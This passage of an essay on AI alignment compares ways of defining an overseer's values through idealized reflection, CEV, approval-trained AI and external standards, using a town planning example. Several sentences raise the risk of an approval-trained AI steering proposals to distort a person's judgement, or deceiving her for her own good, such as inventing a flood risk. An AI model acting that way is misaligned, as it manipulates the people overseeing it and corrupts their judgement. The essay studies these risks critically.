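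The novel that turns altruists into egoists shows how this can go wrong. If the official believes in reading everything with an open mind, her own process includes the novel, and she becomes an egoist. She can foresee this and still think it would be a disaster. Carlsmith gives a similar example about machines that produce bliss. After spending time in them, people regularly conclude that nothing is better, because the machines give the brain the same kind of reward as travel or good food, but a much stronger one. Someone who now cares about other things could predict that the machines would change her mind, but she still wouldn't know whether she would have discovered something or become addicted.

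Other people would choose a process that kept them ignorant. They might fix their beliefs early and avoid anything that could challenge those beliefs. The objection that they wouldn't choose that process if they had reflected more relies on attitudes they don't yet have.

### Appealing to idealized attitudes

Defining the right process of reflection as the one a person would choose after reflection leaves open what kind of reflection they would use to choose it. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select.

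An alternative requirement, that whoever completes a process approves of having done so, is too easy to meet. The new egoist is glad she read the novel because it taught her to look after herself. Someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips would be glad of the brainwashing because it led to more paperclips. The official might come home in favour of the boatyard after a month with the boatbuilders, or in favour of the homes after a month at the housing office, and in either case she could be grateful for what she had learned.

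A more demanding rule would have other people check each step. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years and taking only steps that another ten copies would endorse after a thousand years of their own. He then wonders why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or further copies to check the checkers. Any stopping point seems arbitrary, because a longer process might have found a mistake. In real life, people stop when they run out of time or money, but those limits don't justify a stopping point for a process that is supposed to determine what is valuable.

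CEV relies on idealized attitudes too, since it extrapolates people's wishes in the way they would wish. Yudkowsky recognized that this process needs a starting point, so programmers would write a first version that was merely good enough, and that version would work out which version people would prefer. He saw that different starting points might converge or might lead to different, self-consistent results. If the results differed, he suggested, the process could compare them to see whether one was obviously best. If none is, choosing between them requires a standard, which the process was supposed to supply.

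### Three replies

Nobody has run long enough reflections to find out whether most reasonable processes would reach the same conclusion. If they would, the choice of process might not matter much. The official might favour the boatyard whether she started with the boatbuilders or the housing office, and regardless of what she had eaten that day. But the processes could converge for a bad reason. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information. All the processes would agree, and he might still want to say that they had gone wrong.

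Another reply is to tolerate some indeterminacy. A person's possible idealized selves may disagree about much, but nearly all would refuse to eat bricks. They also don't have to agree on a voting procedure to reject one that makes them all lose horribly. This also explains why Yudkowsky wanted his AI to be more ready to prevent things than to do them. But such agreement settles only the easy cases, as with the town's residents.

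The most useful reply is to look for a process that is better than present judgement, rather than a perfect one. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, apparently Christiano, thinks that what an idealized self would judge good works as a rule of thumb, but not as a definition. People at war or facing a catastrophe could hand a question to versions of themselves who had peace and time to think. Those versions could then choose a slightly better process, and so on in small steps, with the selves at each step endorsing the next.

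The commenter expects this to help most at the beginning, while there are obvious problems to fix, and simple arithmetic suggests another reason for not going too far. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of corrupting the process without anyone noticing. The chance that the process is still sound is

after 10 steps: 0.98¹⁰ = 0.82

after 50 steps: 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36

The first few steps of reflection could be well worth the risk, but later steps have to offer enough improvement to justify the risk. Even the early steps involve value judgements. In a group, they can change who has power over the rest of the process, and the commenter thinks something similar can happen within a person with conflicting desires.

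### Does reflection define her values or reveal them?

Suppose a good process of reflection ends with the official approving the homes. Her approval can be read in two ways, and both have problems. On the constitutive reading, her approval makes the homes the better plan by her values. On the evidential reading, it is only a good sign that they are.

On the constitutive reading, the overseer's values are defined as what she would approve of at the end of the process, so that approval can't diverge from her values, though her signature on Thursday can still be wrong. The danger is that the process may lead her to approve of something she doesn't care about now. If it includes the novel, this definition implies that an official who has given her working life to the town valued only herself.

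A defender could choose a modest process, so that the result stays close to the person. Carlsmith sometimes imagines an endlessly patient ghost of himself who can travel anywhere in space and time but is not much smarter than he is. He trusts the ghost partly because he can understand it. But on the constitutive reading, any mistake that a modest process fails to correct doesn't count as a mistake. If the process is a week's reflection, and the official would still ignore a 1% risk of flooding the hospital afterwards, she counts as right to ignore it.

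The defender could also let her present self veto her idealized self's verdict. Carlsmith has a friend who was distressed to think that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that his friend can reject that self. This seems right, but it treats the idealized self as an adviser. If a person can properly reject the verdict, the verdict didn't settle what was valuable for him.

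A veto could also prevent moral progress. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to reveal which of our ordinary practices we would later see as crimes, as people came to see slavery. Many slave owners would have vetoed the conclusion that slavery was a crime. One could allow the veto only after a fair explanation, but then someone has to decide what is fair and how long the explanation can last, which amounts to designing another process.

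The evidential reading avoids this by defining her values independently of the process, for example by the principles she has long used to plan and to criticize herself. If a process turns her into an egoist, that is evidence that the process has failed. This reading keeps her values tied to what she cares about, but her approval can again diverge from them, because a process that only provides evidence of her values can give the wrong result.

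How much this matters depends on how reliable the process is. Suppose the official thinks it 60% likely that the boatyard is the better plan by her values, and a process has a 90% chance of giving the right answer whichever plan is better. If it favours the boatyard, her confidence should rise to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.93

If a second process is just as reliable, makes its mistakes independently and agrees with the first, her confidence should rise to 0.99. If both processes always make the same mistakes, the second adds no evidence. So on this reading, agreement between processes is good evidence only if they don't share the same blind spots. Her thousand copies do share them, so their agreement isn't good evidence.

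The 90% is also hard to justify. She can test a process on questions she is sure how to answer, such as whether to flood the hospital, and reject any process that fails. But a process that passes may still be unreliable on close questions, which are the ones she needs it for.

A sceptic can also ask what reflection is evidence of. If the official's principles don't rank the boatyard against the homes, reflection has no ranking to reveal. I think this limits the evidential reading but doesn't refute it, since reflection can still correct lapses such as her being swayed by a drawing. When her principles don't settle the question, she has to decide what to care about. Carlsmith thinks that people can't avoid such choices, and that what they would have chosen under other conditions is one more fact to consider when they make them.

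One could hope to avoid the dilemma by reflecting first and leaving the theory for later. Carlsmith once found this attractive but has since become more sceptical, because the argument for it assumes that each person already has a definite process of reflection to carry out. The argument has three cases. If reflection determines what is valuable, it can't go wrong. If value is independent of us but good reflection always finds it, reflection works. If good reflection doesn't always find it, reflection is still our best attempt.

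The choice of reading also affects whether an AI that can predict the outcome of the process exactly should still listen to the official. On the evidential reading it should, because her protests could show that the process had gone wrong.

### A week of reflection

Nobody can run CEV or put a simulated brain in a world of its own. By the time he wrote his Arbital post on approval-direction, Christiano preferred a process that people could carry out, in which they would work with AI assistants for a week or so to produce training data.

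Christiano also had doubts about judging actions instead of whole futures. In *Indirect decision theory*, he accepts that it might be useful to organize an AI around the aim of bringing about good worlds. If so, he isn't sure that choosing highly rated actions would be a satisfactory alternative.

A week per verdict means that there won't be many of them. A hundred officials who each spent fifty weeks a year on this would produce 5,000 verdicts, enough to cover 0.5% of a million plans. An AI would have to predict the verdicts on the rest, and its predictions are a further proxy. Four things now need to match:

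1. the official's values
2. what she would approve of after ideal reflection
3. what she would approve of after a week
4. what the AI predicts she would approve of after a week

(On the constitutive reading, the first two are the same.) Suppose the correlation between each item and the next is 0.9, where 1 means that they match perfectly, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed. The correlation between the AI's prediction and her values is then

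0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

In the riverside model, the AI's choice from a million plans would then be worth about 3.5 on average, compared with 4.86 for a perfect judge's choice. The AI's choice could be worth much less if some of the plans were strange.

Developers can measure only the error in the AI's predictions. They could pick a hundred plans at random, have the official spend a week on each, and compare her verdicts with the AI's predictions. If 95 match, they know that the AI is good at predicting her verdict after a week's reflection on plans like these, but not whether a week is long enough. They could give her a month with a few of the plans and see how often her verdict changes, though a change wouldn't show which verdict was better.

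Getting help from an AI creates its own risk. In the same post, Christiano lists the worry that an AI trained on approval will look for proposals that distort a person's judgement as soon as she sees them. Some researchers think this risk alone rules out training on approval. Perfect oversight excludes deliberate manipulation, but over a week even an honest assistant would decide many times what to mention next, and those choices could influence her judgement.

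### Aims that don't depend on approval

Developers could also avoid using approval where something else can do the job. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers shouldn't align AI with people's combined preferences, because even coherent and widely shared preferences often lead societies to fail. They propose a minimum standard, which they call a floor, and would let AI systems adapt to different people and cultures only above it. The floor has four parts:

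| Aim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Competence | Outcomes chosen in advance, such as whether a patient recovers |
| Factual accuracy | Forecasting scores and tests of whether the AI's confidence is justified |
| Honesty | Whether what the AI asserts matches its own internal probabilities |
| Lawfulness | Whether it respects rules that apply predictably to everyone |

Competence is the goal, and the other three limit how the AI can pursue it. Kazeev and Phan don't let an AI trade honesty for better outcomes, because an AI allowed to do so would learn to lie to people for their own good. For example, a doctor who exaggerates their confidence can persuade a patient to keep taking the medicine. At the riverside, an AI that knew which plan was best would not be allowed to invent a flood to get it approved.

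The riverside road shows why an external standard can work better than approval. Suppose the road has a 10% chance of flooding each winter, but the official is happier with an AI that tells her 1%. One common forecasting score, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where a flood counts as 1 and no flood as 0. Lower scores are better. On average, the two forecasts score

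10% forecast: 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.090

1% forecast: 0.1 × 0.99² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.098

The accurate forecast does better regardless of how the official feels about it. But the difference is so small that detecting it reliably would take a couple of hundred independent forecasts, and many more for rarer disasters.

Much of Kazeev and Phan's evidence against relying on preferences concerns people who lack knowledge. They cite surveys in which people in rich countries underestimated how many of the world's children are vaccinated, and they point out that raters without expertise judge answers by fluency and length. Perfect oversight would remove most of these errors if the AI knew better. Other evidence doesn't quite show what people prefer. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people often get jobs through personal connections, but someone can say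 this and still hate the practice. Stronger evidence is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable.

Under the proposal, people still have to choose the standards. Kazeev and Phan accept that one could judge educational advice by its effect on earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. They would let the user's goal determine the measure, and treat disputes about the goal as legitimate disagreements about values. So the official's approval still matters, because she says what the plan is for. She can also choose a bad measure. If she tells the AI to minimize the number of days on which floods stop traffic, it could close the road permanently.

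They rely on existing benchmarks, audits and safety institutes for the floor itself. They want developers to publish each version with reasons, so that researchers, regulators and the communities it affects can challenge it. To the objection that the floor is a Western idea presented as a neutral one, they concede that the commitment to external benchmarks belongs to a tradition, but argue that the benchmarks don't measure anyone's preferences. This is a good defence of the measurements, since whether the road flooded doesn't depend on anyone's culture. But choosing to count floods instead of boatbuilders' jobs is a value judgement.

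Kazeev and Phan justify their four aims in two ways. First, they describe the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want, which appeals to reflective approval, but they haven't carried out that reflection. Second, they argue that accuracy, competence, honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal, whereas CEV depends entirely on what people would want. This argument is strong for accuracy, since the official needs good forecasts whatever she cares about, but weaker for honesty. They acknowledge that humanity might endorse some well-meant deceptions on reflection, yet they would forbid an AI to deceive people even then. They may be right, but this puts honesty above reflective approval, and someone who disagreed could fairly ask what gives them the authority to do that.

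The floor may also exclude less than they want it to. They object to AI systems that go along with hostility to same-sex relationships, and report that 67 countries still criminalize such relationships. A standard of accuracy would stop an AI from calling homosexuality an illness. But a government can enforce an unjust law predictably, so a standard of predictable rules wouldn't count against the law. Rejecting the law requires a view about how people ought to treat each other, which none of the four measurements includes.

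External standards can still settle many questions that would otherwise depend on approval. The official doesn't have to rate how convincing a flood forecast sounds if she can check the AI's record. If she chooses a measure openly, residents can dispute it in a way they couldn't dispute her weakness for handsome drawings. But there is no benchmark for whether the boatyard matters more than forty homes. On questions like that, Kazeev and Phan would have the AI present the range of reasonable views and not impose an answer.
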